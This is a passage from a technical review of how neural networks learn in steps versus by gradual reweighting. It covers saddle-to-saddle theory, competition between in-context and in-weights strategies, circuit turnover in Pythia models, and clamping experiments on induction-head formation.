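- Making all modes equally strong removes every plateau but the first in a linear network. In the attention network, the plateaus get shorter but remain.
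- Larger random initial weights shorten the plateaus in both.

A more surprising prediction is that a linear network should also learn in steps from large initial weights, as long as those weights are close to low rank. In the simulation, the loss fell from the start, then alternated between plateaus and drops. Learning in steps depends on being near an invariant manifold, and small initial weights are the usual way to get close to one.

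Zhang and colleagues also trained two-layer linear and ReLU networks to tell apart pairs of handwritten digits. The networks had 1,000 hidden neurons and initial weights of around one millionth. Both kinds showed clear plateaus, and each of the two drops in the loss coincided with the growth of one more singular value in the first layer's weights. The middle plateau lasted longer for digits that are harder to distinguish, such as 3 and 5, than for 0 and 1. In the linear network, the strength that governs this plateau is 1.38 for 3 versus 5 and 3.90 for 0 versus 1, so the difference is in the direction the half-rise formula predicts. The data are real, but the task is tiny and the initial weights are much smaller than usual.

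### Dormant and active neurons

It would be more useful still to know in advance what a network will learn next, and when. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, offer a procedure that predicts this for two-layer networks with very small initial weights. It treats each neuron as either active or dormant, where a dormant neuron has weights too close to zero to affect the output. At the start all neurons are dormant. Two steps then alternate:

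1. *Dormant neurons compete.* Each one turns its weights towards the direction of greatest utility. Its utility is the average, over all inputs, of its own output multiplied by the residual, the part of the target that the active neurons still get wrong. The higher the utility, the faster the neuron grows. The loss stays flat during this step, which ends when the first neuron's weights reach a size of 1.
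2. *Active neurons cooperate.* The new neuron joins the active ones, and together they reduce the loss until they can't reduce it any further. This is the drop. It leaves a new residual, which changes the utility of every neuron that is still dormant.

The separation occurs because a neuron with very small weights changes direction much faster than it grows. If r is the size of its weights, their direction changes at a rate proportional to r^(κ−2) and their size at a rate proportional to r^(κ−1), where κ is at least 2 and depends on the type of network. When r is close to zero, the weights reach a good direction long before they are large enough for the neuron to influence the others.

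Kunin and colleagues applied the procedure to modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p. Interpretability researchers had already found that trained networks solve this task with Fourier features, cosine waves of particular frequencies, but they had no theory of the order in which the waves appear. According to the new analysis, the network learns one frequency at a time, starting with the one that has the largest coefficient in the encoding of the numbers.

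In their example p is 20, and the encoding is a sum of three waves with coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5. A network with 18 neurons learned them in that order, and its neurons split into groups that each handled one frequency. Until it is learned, each wave adds its squared coefficient divided by p to the loss, so the predicted plateaus are at about 6.56, 1.56 and 0.31, and the loss ends at zero. The theory also gives a minimum wait before each wave is learned. Other things being equal, halving a wave's coefficient makes that minimum eight times as long.

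This is the closest the theory comes to a circuit that interpretability researchers have independently studied, but the set-up is favourable to the theory. The network trained on all 400 possible sums, so the result concerns the order of learning, not generalisation to unseen sums. The analysis of the drops also assumes that all the neurons for one frequency become active at once. In the most common encoding, which represents each number by a single 1 in a row of zeros, all the coefficients are equal, so the rule gives no order.

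### What is proved, and for which networks

The most complete proof concerns diagonal linear networks. In these networks, each input has its own pair of weights, and the product of the pair is the input's learned coefficient. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) describes the entire path of training, including every saddle it visits and the time of every jump. The proof requires only mild conditions on the data, but it applies in the limit where the initial weights approach zero. Kunin and colleagues prove that their procedure gives the same path in this limit.

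For ordinary two-layer linear networks, which do mix their inputs, the result depends on the data and the starting point. With whitened inputs, Martin and colleagues prove the full sequence of saddles from the randomly oriented start described above. For correlated inputs, Kunin and colleagues offer a formula for the sequence that fits their simulations well but remains a conjecture. Zhang and colleagues say that in this more general case, theorists understand the approach to the first saddle after the origin but not to the later ones.

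Deep ReLU networks are harder to analyze, partly because the ReLU function has a kink at zero, which rules out the usual analysis of curvature at the origin. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, study only the first escape. They prove that in the fastest escape direction, the later layers are close to rank one. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value exceeds the others by a factor that grows at least as fast as ℓ^(1/4), so the guaranteed factor doubles only when ℓ becomes sixteen times as large. The first layers can have a higher rank, and they construct a dataset for which the first layer has rank two. In linear networks, all layers are close to rank one during the first escape.

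The wait also depends on depth. With two layers, it grows with the logarithm of 1/(initial weight size). Bantzis and colleagues show that with L > 2 layers, it grows roughly as (1/initial weight size)^(L−2) if the network starts along an escape direction. Halving the initial weights of such a network with three layers therefore about doubles the wait.

The theorem describes the fastest direction of escape from the origin, but training might leave along a slower one. The idea that deep ReLU networks then visit a series of saddles of increasing complexity is a conjecture, based on the theory of linear networks and on plateaus observed in other researchers' experiments.

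Zhang and colleagues' results are broader but establish less. Their theorems about saddles and invariant manifolds cover deep networks, including ones with attention. But the existence of a saddle doesn't show that training goes near it, and their account of how training moves from one saddle to the next covers only two-layer networks and is partly heuristic. Their deep networks did learn in steps in simulations, so they conjecture that the same two causes operate in each layer. It's also unknown whether they have found all the saddles. If they had, each plateau would indicate that the network was using a solution that a narrower network could express, but we can't yet draw that conclusion from a plateau.

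Even some two-layer networks don't fit the theory. The tanh function, an S-shaped alternative to ReLU, is almost a straight line near zero. A tanh network with small initial weights therefore behaves like a linear one at first, and its weights become close to rank one. But rank-one weights don't form an invariant manifold for tanh, so nothing keeps the network near a one-unit solution, and the theory doesn't predict what happens after the first drop.

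None of these proofs covers the transformers in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. Those models have many layers, softmax attention and initial weights that are not vanishingly small. In practice, developers also train language models with optimizers such as Adam or Muon, which rescale the updates and could change which direction grows fastest. The theory shows that ordinary gradient descent can produce plateaus and sudden drops without any sudden change in the data, but whether it explains the induction transition is an open question.

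### Does a step replace what came before?

In the worked example, the strong mode reaches a strength of 3 and stays there while the weak mode grows, so nothing is replaced. If a researcher ablated the weak mode at the end, the network would go back to computing exactly what it did on the middle plateau. With whitened inputs, this holds for any number of modes, because each new solution is the old one plus one more mode. Modular addition works the same way, because waves of different frequencies don't interfere.

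Once the inputs are correlated, a step can remove something. Pesme and Flammarion work through an example with two coefficients whose correct values are −0.2 and 2. Training visits these points:

(0, 0) → (0.2, 0) → (0, 1.6) → (−0.2, 2)

The first coefficient becomes active first, with the wrong sign. Its input is correlated with the second input, so a positive value partly makes up for the missing second coefficient. When the second coefficient becomes active, this substitute is no longer useful, and the first coefficient returns to zero in the same jump. It can't go straight to −0.2 because, in the limit of vanishing initial weights, a coefficient has to stay dormant for a time before it can change sign. The middle step is therefore a true replacement of one active coefficient by the other, but a temporary one, since the first coefficient becomes active again in the last step with the opposite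 sign.

According to Bantzis and colleagues, neurons in two-layer ReLU networks tend to gather into groups that each act as a single neuron, and a later step in learning can either add a new group or split an existing one in two. A split leaves two altered versions of the old group, so neither "added" nor "replaced" describes the change well.

The transformer that Chen, Lin and colleagues analyse comes closest to the gradual-reweighting reading. This one-layer model trains on sequences in which the next token depends only on the current one, with one token much more common than the rest. The weights that represent tokens and produce the output grow first, while attention stays close to its tiny initial values. Training then reaches a second saddle, where only the attention weights have an unstable direction. These weights grow exponentially, so training escapes the saddle and attention quickly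 concentrates on the common token. But their growth also changes how the model represents tokens, which gradually weakens the concentration. Another cycle starts later, when the model begins to distinguish the rare tokens. The team derives these stages mathematically for the artificial sequences and reports similar cycles in experiments on two real-text datasets, WikiText and TinyStories.

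## The case for gradual reweighting

A network can acquire its mechanisms in abrupt steps and still spend most of its training changing how much each one contributes to its output. The gradual-reweighting reading is about this second process. Its best evidence comes from a small transformer that first learns to copy answers from its prompt and then, over a much longer period, comes to rely on what it has memorised.

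### Two ways to label a character

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer on Omniglot, a set of handwritten character images. Each sequence shows two images with their labels and then a third image, the query, which the network has to label. One of the first two images always shows the same character as the query, usually in a different drawing. Each character also keeps the same label throughout training.

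The network can therefore find the matching image and copy its label, which is in-context learning, or it can remember which label belongs to which character. The network takes a long time to memorize the labels, because there are 12,800 characters with 20 drawings of each.

The network did end up using information stored in its weights, but not in the way the team expected. From the two labels in the prompt, it chooses the one its weights associate with the query. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning, or CIWL. This strategy fails when the correct label isn't in the prompt. In that case, even in a run 16 times as long as the main one, the network gave the correct label only 0.08% of the time, compared with about 0.008% for guessing.

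To follow the two strategies separately, the team tested each checkpoint on prompts that never occur in training:

| Test | Prompt | Meaning of the score |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | A matching image, but with new labels (0 and 1) | Memory is useless, so a score above 50% requires copying |
| CIWL | The query's usual label, but no matching image | Copying is useless, so a score above 50% requires memory |
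| Conflict | A matching image, but with the two usual labels swapped | 100% means pure copying, 0% means pure CIWL |

Only the two labels in the prompt count as possible answers, so guessing gives 50% on all three tests. Suppose character X always had the label 24 in training and character Y the label 25. The conflict test swaps these labels in the prompt, then asks about X. A network that copies the label from the prompt answers 25, and one that uses CIWL answers 24.

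In-context learning came first. From about 3 million to 20 million sequences, the network could do both. Over that period, accuracy on the conflict test fell from a peak above 50%, where copying dominated, towards zero. With 32 sequences per training step, the overlap lasted roughly 530,000 steps. Different initial weights changed the timing but not the general shape of the curves, and the order of the data made hardly any difference.

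The conflict test alone would be weaker evidence, because a network that had lost both strategies and was guessing could also score 50%. The other two tests rule this out, since the network performs above chance on each while the balance shifts.

### Combining layers from different checkpoints

Singh and colleagues then built hybrid networks to find out which part of the network was responsible for the shift. Each hybrid combined two checkpoints of the same run, taking the embedding (which turns inputs into vectors) and layer 1 from one, and layer 2 and the output weights from the other.

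In one experiment, each hybrid network combined layer 2 from the end of training, when CIWL dominated, with layer 1 from a different checkpoint. After the initial flat stretch of training, the hybrids behaved almost exactly like the checkpoints that supplied their layer 1. When layer 1 came from an early checkpoint, the hybrid copied from the prompt, even though its layer 2 came from a network that no longer did. In the other experiment, layer 1 was fixed at one checkpoint while layer 2 came from later ones. The balance between the strategies stayed about where it had been at the layer 1 checkpoint.

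So layer 2 hardly changed in any way that mattered after it first formed, and the shift took place in layer 1. The team's account of how this works is as follows:

1. While the network learns in context, it uses the usual induction circuit. Previous-token heads in layer 1 add information about each image to the label after it, and a layer-2 head copies the label that matches the query.
2. Later, the layer-1 heads attend to the label itself. The team believes they turn the label into something like a typical example of its character.
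3. The layer-2 head still looks for the label that matches the query and copies it. But the match now depends on what the network remembers about the label, and the neighbouring image no longer matters.

The last step has direct support. In the finished network, ablating layer 1's contribution to the keys in layer 2 cut accuracy on the CIWL test from 98.7% to 57.5%. This dependence is a little surprising, because a one-layer network can learn CIWL.

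A researcher who only located the induction heads at the start and end of the overlap would find the same heads in the same layer. About half of the old circuit survived and changed its function because its input changed, so neither "a new circuit appeared" nor "the old circuit faded" describes this well.

### Rivals that share parts

The shared layer also helps explain why in-context learning appears even though the network later abandons it. Singh and colleagues trained a network on data in which the characters had new labels in every sequence, so it could solve the task only by copying. The network got stuck on a plateau, but it quickly learned to copy when they gave it a fixed layer 2 from the end of an ordinary run.

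Layer 2 might have been part of a copying circuit earlier in the ordinary run. To rule that out, the team took layer 2 from a network whose training data allowed only CIWL. Copying still emerged, but only if the weights came from between roughly 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. CIWL therefore produces layer 2 weights that in-context learning can use, but only during part of training.

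The dependence is weaker in the other direction. When the team prevented layer 1 from attending to the previous token, in-context learning never appeared, but CIWL developed on nearly the same schedule. This is some of the strongest support for the reweighting reading, because it suggests that CIWL, the later strategy, was growing in parallel with in-context learning and didn't have to be built out of it.

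The team condensed all this into a toy model with four vectors. Copying is right only if *a*, *b* and *c* all match their targets, and CIWL only if *d*, *b* and *c* do. Sharing *b* and *c* represents the common layer 2, while *a* and *d* represent the two possible functions of layer 1. Gradient descent adjusts all four vectors to reduce

loss = (copying error + μ) × (CIWL error) + α × (length of *a*)² × (length of *d*)²

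The first part is a product, so either strategy can reduce it. The constant μ makes CIWL better in the long run, because perfect CIWL reduces the product to zero, while perfect copying still leaves μ times the CIWL error. The second part is the competition term, which disappears only if *a* or *d* shrinks to zero. CIWL is slower to learn because *d* has 160 entries and the other vectors have 20.

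In simulations, the copying error drops quickly and later rises as *d* develops and the competition term pushes *a* back to zero. CIWL also gets slightly worse for a short time when copying is almost fully learned, then resumes improving. The team had not noticed this setback in the transformer, but found it when they went back to its loss on the CIWL test.

In the toy model, setting μ = 0 stops the shift because copying then has no long-run disadvantage. Singh and colleagues tried to achieve this by making the matching image in the prompt identical to the query, which makes copying easier. In-context learning then lasted to the end of training. It also lasted in a 12-layer transformer with neurons, although it had not fully faded in that model's ordinary run either.

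It is less certain how far the result generalises. The two-layer network developed in-context learning only with one way of encoding positions, and it went straight to in-weights strategies when there were too few characters and drawings. With more neurons, in-context learning in one setting faded and then came back, so it was hard to tell what the final balance between the two strategies would be.

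### Shifts in the other direction

Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, found shifts from copying to memory and from memory to copying, which makes it less likely that the shift is a peculiarity of in-context learning. They trained four-layer transformers on two tasks. The first was a version of Omniglot with 1,623 characters, each labelled 0 or 1. In the second, the prompt contained ten points from a sine curve, and the network predicted another point on it. The curve changed from one training step to the next, and the team controlled how similar each curve was to the last.

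They too used prompts on which the two strategies disagree, and scored the network's preference as

preference for the prompt = memory error / (prompt error + memory error)

The memory error is how far the network's answer is from the one it would give from memory, and the prompt error is how far its answer is from the one the prompt implies. On Omniglot with permanently fixed labels, the network began by using the prompt and gradually shifted to memory. On moderately stable sine curves, it began by using memory and shifted to the prompt.

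Ku and colleagues explain this by how hard each strategy is to learn. They estimated the difficulty by adding up the loss over a whole training run in which only that strategy worked well. On Omniglot, matching two images is easier to learn than memorising 1,623 labels. For the sine curves, memorising one approximate curve is easier than learning to fit a curve to ten points. In each case the network started with the easier strategy.

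They then made memorization easier by cutting the number of characters from 1,623 to 100, in a setting where labels changed very rarely and the prompt was right 95% of the time. With the full set, the network relied mainly on the prompt throughout training. With 100 characters, it relied strongly on memory at first and later switched to the prompt. This is better evidence than the comparison between tasks, which differ in many other ways.

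Neither strategy necessarily replaces the other. When the labels in the prompt were always right, the Omniglot network kept using them even if no label ever changed. Identical images had a similar effect in Singh and colleagues' experiment. A long shift from one strategy to another seems to happen only if the second is slower to learn but eventually better.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, give the reweighting reading its most exact form. In one of their tasks, each sequence consists of coloured balls drawn from one of a fixed number of urns, and the network predicts the next ball. A memorising predictor works out which of the training urns the balls probably come from. A generalising predictor allows for any possible urn and relies on the colours seen so far. According to the theory, the network's prediction at any point in training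 is a weighted average:

prediction = P × (memorising prediction) + (1 − P) × (generalising prediction)

P is the probability that an ideal Bayesian learner would assign to the memorising strategy. It rises as the learner sees more training data on which memorising does better, and it is lower when there are more urns, because memorising is then more complex. With few urns, the network memorises almost from the start. With an intermediate number, it generalises first and memorises later. The theory also predicts that the delay before memorising grows more than proportionally with the number of urns.

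With only three adjustable parameters, the formula predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, on this task and two others. It used no information about the weights, which makes the fit impressive but limits what it can establish. Two circuits with changing shares of the output would produce the same results as a single circuit whose answers lie in between. Ku and colleagues' preference score has the same weakness, since a network that predicted a curve halfway between the two targets would score 0.5. The hybrid networks are more informative because they connect the shift to particular weights.

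A weight can also change quickly. P is an S-shaped function of the evidence (strictly, of the log odds), so even when evidence accumulates at a steady rate, P changes slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again.

### Agreement after step 2,000

All of these networks are small and trained on artificial tasks. The agreement circuit that Yao and colleagues followed in pythia-1b is the best evidence that something similar happens in a language model trained on ordinary text. Their detailed measurements show that L13 H7 slowly replaced L15 H7 as the leading head once accuracy was high. Each head's score is the lower of its necessity and its sufficiency. The last column gives the number of neurons at the subject's position, counting from the most important, needed to reach 50% on both measures.

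| Step | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49% | 31% | under 4% | 555 |
| 5,000 | 51% | 24% | 12% | 83 |
| 8,000 | 43% | 18% | 22% | 42 |
| 18,000 | 25% | 15% | 41% | 21 |
| 50,000 | 9% | 14% | 55% | 41 |
| 143,000 | 4% | 14% | 67% | 31 |

L13 H7 passed 10% of its final score before step 5,000 and 90% only after step 50,000. Its transition width is therefore more than 45,000 steps, or about a third of training, while nearly all of the rise in accuracy took under 1,500 steps. The intermediate scores rule out a single switch from one head to the other, although a series of smaller jumps could have occurred between the checkpoints.

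The neurons shifted gradually along with the heads. To find out which head a neuron feeds, Yao and colleagues swapped in the neuron's activation from the partner sentence and measured the effect on the verb. They then repeated the swap while holding one head at its original value. Any part of the effect that disappeared must have passed through that head.

Meanwhile the circuit became much sparser, mainly by dropping neurons. Of the 83 neurons needed at step 5,000, 70 were among the 555 needed at step 2,000. All 21 needed at step 18,000 were among the 42 needed at step 8,000. The count rose again later. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* reports a similar trend on its own task, where the number of components needed to recover 80% of the behaviour fell from 24 at step 1,000 to 13 at step 143,000.

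Sparsification seems to be typical in pythia-410m. In the eight of ten runs without training problems, the number of neurons needed fell from between 345 and 766 at step 2,000 to between 6 and 58 at the end. Six of the ten runs ended with a different leading head from the one they had at step 2,000. These changes had no consistent direction, with the new head in an earlier layer in three runs, a later layer in two, and the same layer in one.

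Yao and colleagues don't know why this happens. They suggest that the early circuit forms somewhat by chance from features that are already useful, then serves as a scaffold for a more specialised circuit.

### Stable algorithms, changing components

Researchers had seen components change beneath stable behaviour before. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, traced circuits for four simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One task is to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the finished models, the circuit has three stages:

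1. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice.
2. Other heads use this to steer later attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output, while copy-suppression heads push down the repeated one.

For each stage, the team compared the effect of ablating its heads with the effect of ablating everything that could have played the same part. The stages generally accounted for more than half of the total effect, and these shares stayed stable after the circuit had formed, even though the functions of individual heads changed. In pythia-160m, one name-mover head, L4 H6, acquired its function after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly lost it at about 30 billion. Towards the end of training, L5 H9, the main head for continuing ordered sequences such as days of the week, lost its function just as L11 H0 was gaining it.

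Tigges and colleagues conclude that the algorithm survives while its components turn over. The distinction is useful, but their test favours that conclusion. They worked out the algorithm from finished models and then looked for it at checkpoints where all the necessary types of head had already appeared, so they could not have found a different algorithm earlier in training. The below-chance period that *Copying Before Suppression* examines occurs on this same task, with its low point in the first 3,000 steps. The agreement circuit isn't a perfect example of a stable algorithm either. L15 H7 took its information almost entirely from the subject, but by the end of training L13 H7 was also using the preposition, which had about half the effect of the subject.

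Tigges and colleagues also measured overlap, the number of components that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits in larger models were generally more stable, but the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" changed considerably even late in training. Overlap with the final circuit tended to rise during training, while components entered and left the circuit at every checkpoint.

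Some of that movement could be measurement noise, because a component close to the cut-off can drop out of the circuit without having changed much. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, estimated this noise by measuring everything twice. He studied 169 features of the Python language, such as the keyword "for", in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained on two trillion tokens. For each feature, he selected the 5% of neurons that responded most strongly. Two equivalent sets of prompts gave selections that overlapped by 84% at the same checkpoint, so a 16% difference counts as noise.

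The real turnover was much larger. Near the end of training, the selections still changed by a further 30 percentage points over 20,000–30,000 steps, and none of the 169 settled. For 16 features, Wilam could also measure the loss at places where the grammar determines the next token. This loss stopped falling within the first 4% of training, but the neurons selected at each checkpoint continued to grow in importance. Ablating them did more damage than ablating random ones, and the gap grew from 0.06 nats at the first checkpoint to 0.25 after 84 billion tokens and 0.40 at the end.

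These results support the idea that change continues beneath stable behaviour, but they fit less well with the idea that old mechanisms linger at reduced strength. When Wilam ablated the neurons selected at 84 billion tokens in the model at the end of training, he could not distinguish the effect from that of ablating random neurons. But neurons that left a selection returned at a later checkpoint in 57% of cases, compared with 17% for similar neurons outside it. He describes a lasting pool of suitable neurons from which the model uses a changing sample. This is a looser kind of coexistence than two strategies with shifting shares.

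### Quick formation, slow shifts

A slow change in two mechanisms' shares doesn't show that either formed slowly. In Singh and colleagues' network, the layer 2 induction heads appeared in a quick phase change after the initial flat stretch, and the long shift started only once they were in place. A researcher could reasonably report abrupt formation from the first few million sequences and reweighting from the next 17 million.

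The same is true of agreement. At step 512, pythia-1b could not do the task at all. By step 1,000, L15 H2 and L15 H7 scored 48% and 43%. The first heads to carry the information therefore became important within a few hundred steps, and only their decline was slow. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) finds a similar pattern for induction heads in the same model. The number of induction heads stabilises by about 6 billion tokens, or 2% of training. Two of the final three are in place by then, but which heads make up the set can still change.

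Wilam's data can't settle how the neurons' roles formed. He had expected to see them form, but nearly all the features already had a definite set of neurons at his first checkpoint, after 4.19 billion tokens.

Slow shifts can also end in replacement. Singh and colleagues' network eventually lost its ability to learn in context, and L15 H7, once the leading head, fell to a score of 4%. In these two cases, "coexistence" was a long transition from one mechanism to another. L15 H2 is a better example of a mechanism that remains in use with a smaller share, since its score stayed at about 14% from step 50,000 to the end. These scores alone can't show whether a mechanism with almost no influence is gone or dormant.

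The turnover is sometimes sudden, as it was for L4 H6 in pythia-160m. Two of the ten pythia-410m runs had abrupt increases in loss late in training, and the number of neurons needed for subject-verb agreement jumped at the same points. In one of these runs, none of the 12 neurons needed at step 50,000 were among the 30 needed at the end, even though the model could still make verbs agree.

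## A third view on which gradual parts combine into a sudden change

Unlike the competing strategies in the last section, which could each lower the loss alone, the parts of a single circuit depend on each other. A previous-token head contributes little to induction if no later head uses its output, and the later head has little to match without that output. On the combined-parts view, this dependence explains the sudden change. Each part could improve steadily if the others were ready, but the circuit lowers the loss only once all of them work.

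### A product of three numbers

The simplest model of this has three adjustable numbers, a, b and c, whose product should equal 1:

L = ½(1 − abc)²

With very small steps, gradient descent changes a at the rate

da/dt = bc(1 − abc)

and changes b and c in the same way. The factor 1 − abc is the remaining error. Because of the factor bc, a hardly moves while b and c are small, however large the error is.

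Every free variable starts at 0.1. If all three are free, they stay equal, and their common value x follows dx/dt = x²(1 − x³). Holding c at 1 changes this to dx/dt = x(1 − x²), and holding both b and c at 1 leaves da/dt = 1 − a. Integrating from 0.1 to 0.5 gives the times in the second column. Time is again the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

| Held at 1 | Time for a to reach 0.5 | Time for the first 10% of the fall in loss | Time for the next 80% |
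|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.1 | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| c | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| b and c | 0.6 | 0.05 | 1.1 |

Only the last curve has no plateau. Its loss falls fastest at the start and then levels off exponentially. When c is held at 1, the loss starts falling at about a fifteenth of its later peak speed, and when nothing is held, it starts at about a thousandth.

The third factor makes the wait much longer. All the free variables start close to a saddle at zero. With two factors, a small displacement ε lowers the loss by about ε² and grows exponentially, whereas with three it lowers the loss by only about ε³. The three-factor loss surface has no curvature at the origin, so early growth follows dx/dt = x², which is much slower. Starting from 0.05 instead of 0.1 adds 0.7 units of time to the two-factor wait and 10 units to the three-factor wait.

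The product rises suddenly for two reasons. The first is multiplication, which sharpens the rise modestly. If a, b and c each rose in a straight line from 0.1 to 1, the middle 80% of the rise would take 80% of the period for each number and 56% for the product. The second is feedback, since growth in each number speeds up the other two. When all three are free, a grows at a rate of 0.01 at first and 0.22 when it reaches 0.5. Feedback accounts for most of the plateau, and it affects each number as well as the product. The transition width is 4.8 for a and 2.0 for the product.

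### Supplying parts of the circuit during training

Fixing half of an induction circuit while the rest learns is harder than fixing b and c in an equation. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called clamping. At every training step, the program overwrites chosen activations with ideal values, and gradient descent trains everything else. The idea comes from optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to control particular neurons.

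The network and the prompts had the same form as in that later work, but the labels were random in every sequence, so the network could only succeed by copying. Accuracy first plateaued at 50%, when the network had narrowed the answer to the two labels in the prompt but couldn't choose between them. Then the loss dropped and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

Singh and colleagues divide the induction circuit's work into five computations. The layer-1 head performs two of them, attending to the previous token and copying it forward. The layer-2 head performs the other three. It finds where in the residual stream to read its queries, keys and values, matches the query image to the right label, and copies that label to the output. Reading queries and keys is part of matching, while reading values, the information a head takes from the positions it attends to, is part of copying the label.

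The team used a single layer-2 head to keep the experiment simple. They had already trained networks with all but one of the layer-2 heads switched off throughout, and every such network still showed a plateau and a drop, only later. If one head is enough to produce the transition, the interaction that makes it sharp has to be between the parts of one circuit. This contradicts Barez and colleagues, who attribute the sharp transition in these experiments to the combined effect of many heads.

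The clamps gave these results:

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| All of layer 1's part | Matching and label copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Label copying | Layer 1's part and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
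| Layer 1's part and label copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| Layer 1's part and matching | Label copying | Smooth exponential |

The attention pattern of the previous-token head is a popular measure of how far an induction circuit has developed, but supplying a perfect version of it barely changed the curve. The plateau disappeared only when one part was left to learn. Singh and colleagues therefore group the five computations into three subcircuits: previous-token copying in layer 1, matching, and label copying. Researchers had often suspected that the interaction of the first two caused the phase change, and had mostly assumed that label copying was easy.

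The team also tried partial clamps, in which the layer-2 head gave most of its attention to the correct label and the rest to the wrong one (70% and 30% at one setting). As the team weakened the clamp, the curve changed from a fast exponential to a slow one, and when the head attended equally to both labels, the usual plateau and drop returned. We would expect this from the product model, because a partly developed partner should provide part of the benefit.

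None of the clamps left layer 1's part to learn by itself, so its smoothness is inferred from the other results. The clamp on layer 1 also makes the task slightly easier, because layer 2 receives image and label information separately, whereas an ordinary network adds the two together. Forcing every layer-1 head to attend to the previous token severely slowed learning. The team suspects that some of those heads normally help with label copying, so the three parts may be less separate than the table suggests.

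### Which part causes a delay

The division is useful if it explains something besides the loss curves that led to it. Singh and colleagues tested the division by making the data more varied in two ways, adding more classes of character and adding more labels. Each change delayed the phase change, and the two delays look alike in the ordinary loss curves.

Clamping separated matching from label copying. With more classes, only matching took longer to learn, and with more labels, only copying did. This makes sense, since telling more characters apart requires a more precise match, and choosing among more possible answers requires more precise copying. When the team supplied only layer 1's part and let the other two learn together, adding classes and adding labels each caused a delay again, and the team could no longer tell which part was responsible.

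The team found the division into subcircuits with all five sets of initial weights they tried. The results on classes and labels held for most of these sets, although in some runs a network with 15 labels learned as quickly as one with 10. The team suggests that a larger vocabulary might make induction heads form later in language models by making copying harder, but they tested this only on their small networks.

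### Why clamping is stronger evidence than checkpoints

An easier method would be to save checkpoints from an ordinary run and track each part separately, but the product model shows why this can mislead. Setting b and c to 1 and calculating the loss with the value of a from each checkpoint isolates the quality of a. At time 5, a is only 0.2 and this loss is still 0.32, compared with 0.41 at the start. Most of the fall comes later, so a also seems to have a plateau and a drop. But if b and c had been 1 throughout training, a would have reached 0.99 by time 5. The measurement is accurate, but a grew slowly in the ordinary run because b and c were still small.

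Singh and colleagues found the same problem in the real network. At each checkpoint of an ordinary run, they gave the layer-2 head a perfect attention pattern and measured the loss to see how well the network had learned label copying. They did the same with a perfect previous-token pattern. Label copying improved earlier, but both measurements had a plateau and a drop. Only clamped training showed that label copying can be learned smoothly. The rest of the circuit still contains parts whose learning depends on each other.

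Ablating saved checkpoints has the same limit, because it shows only what the output depends on at that step. Clamping, like Olsson and colleagues' smeared keys, changes how training proceeds. If a plateau disappears under a clamp, it must have depended on what the clamp supplied.

The method of clamping matters too. The team tried freezing the weights of a finished layer 1 taken from another run, and layer 2 learned much faster if that run had the same initial weights. Different finished networks store the same information in different directions of the residual stream, so a new layer 2 has to learn which directions to read. The team therefore clamped activations instead of weights.

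Clamping also has drawbacks. A researcher has to know the circuit well enough to supply ideal values. The team estimates that each training iteration takes about three times as much compute as an iteration of a checkpoint measurement, though clamped networks need fewer iterations. More fundamentally, a clamped run shows how a part develops when the parts it works with are already finished, which never happens in ordinary training.

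### Nineteen numbers, of which three matter

The product model is only an analogy for an induction circuit. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar model from a simplified transformer. The prompts contain N items, each followed by its label, and then a query that repeats one of the items. The network has two attention layers with one head each and a linear output layer. Each attention layer places its output alongside its input instead of adding the two, which keeps different kinds of information separate.

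If the vectors have D entries, this network has 28D² weights, or 114,688 when D is 64. Muşat and colleagues prove that 19 numbers describe all of them throughout training, whatever the size of D. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that each step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and that rotating all the items and labels together leaves the data distribution unchanged. Such a rotation must then leave the average gradient unchanged too. The only square matrices that every rotation leaves unchanged are multiples of the identity matrix, so a block of weights reduces to one number. Blocks that handle positions need two, because the set-up links the position codes of items and labels in a fixed way.

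When the team trained the network, just three of these 19 pseudo-parameters became large:

- α makes each label attend to the item before it.
- β makes the query attend to the label that carries the matching item.
- γ sends the retrieved label to the output.

These three numbers correspond closely to the three subcircuits that Singh and colleagues found by clamping. In another run, Muşat and colleagues allowed only these three numbers to change. The network learned the task in nearly the same way and slightly faster, so the other 16 weren't needed, even as temporary support.

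With only three numbers to follow, the team could work out when each one develops. They count a number as having emerged when it passes ½, and they prove that γ always comes first, then β, then α:

1. Before training, attention is spread evenly, so each layer returns an average of what it can see. The average contains a little of the right label, about one part in N. Sending it to the output is slightly better than predicting nothing, so γ grows, and it emerges after a time proportional to N.
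2. With γ in place, better matching would help. Layer 1 is still averaging over everything up to the current position, but each item makes up a larger share of the average at its own label than at any later position. This faint trace is enough for β to start growing, at a rate of about 1/N².
3. With β and γ in place, the gradient on α is very strong, and α emerges quickly.

The total time grows with N², so for long prompts, doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples it. The experiments agree with this. The proof of the timing makes further assumptions, including that only the three numbers can change and that the query always repeats the last item.

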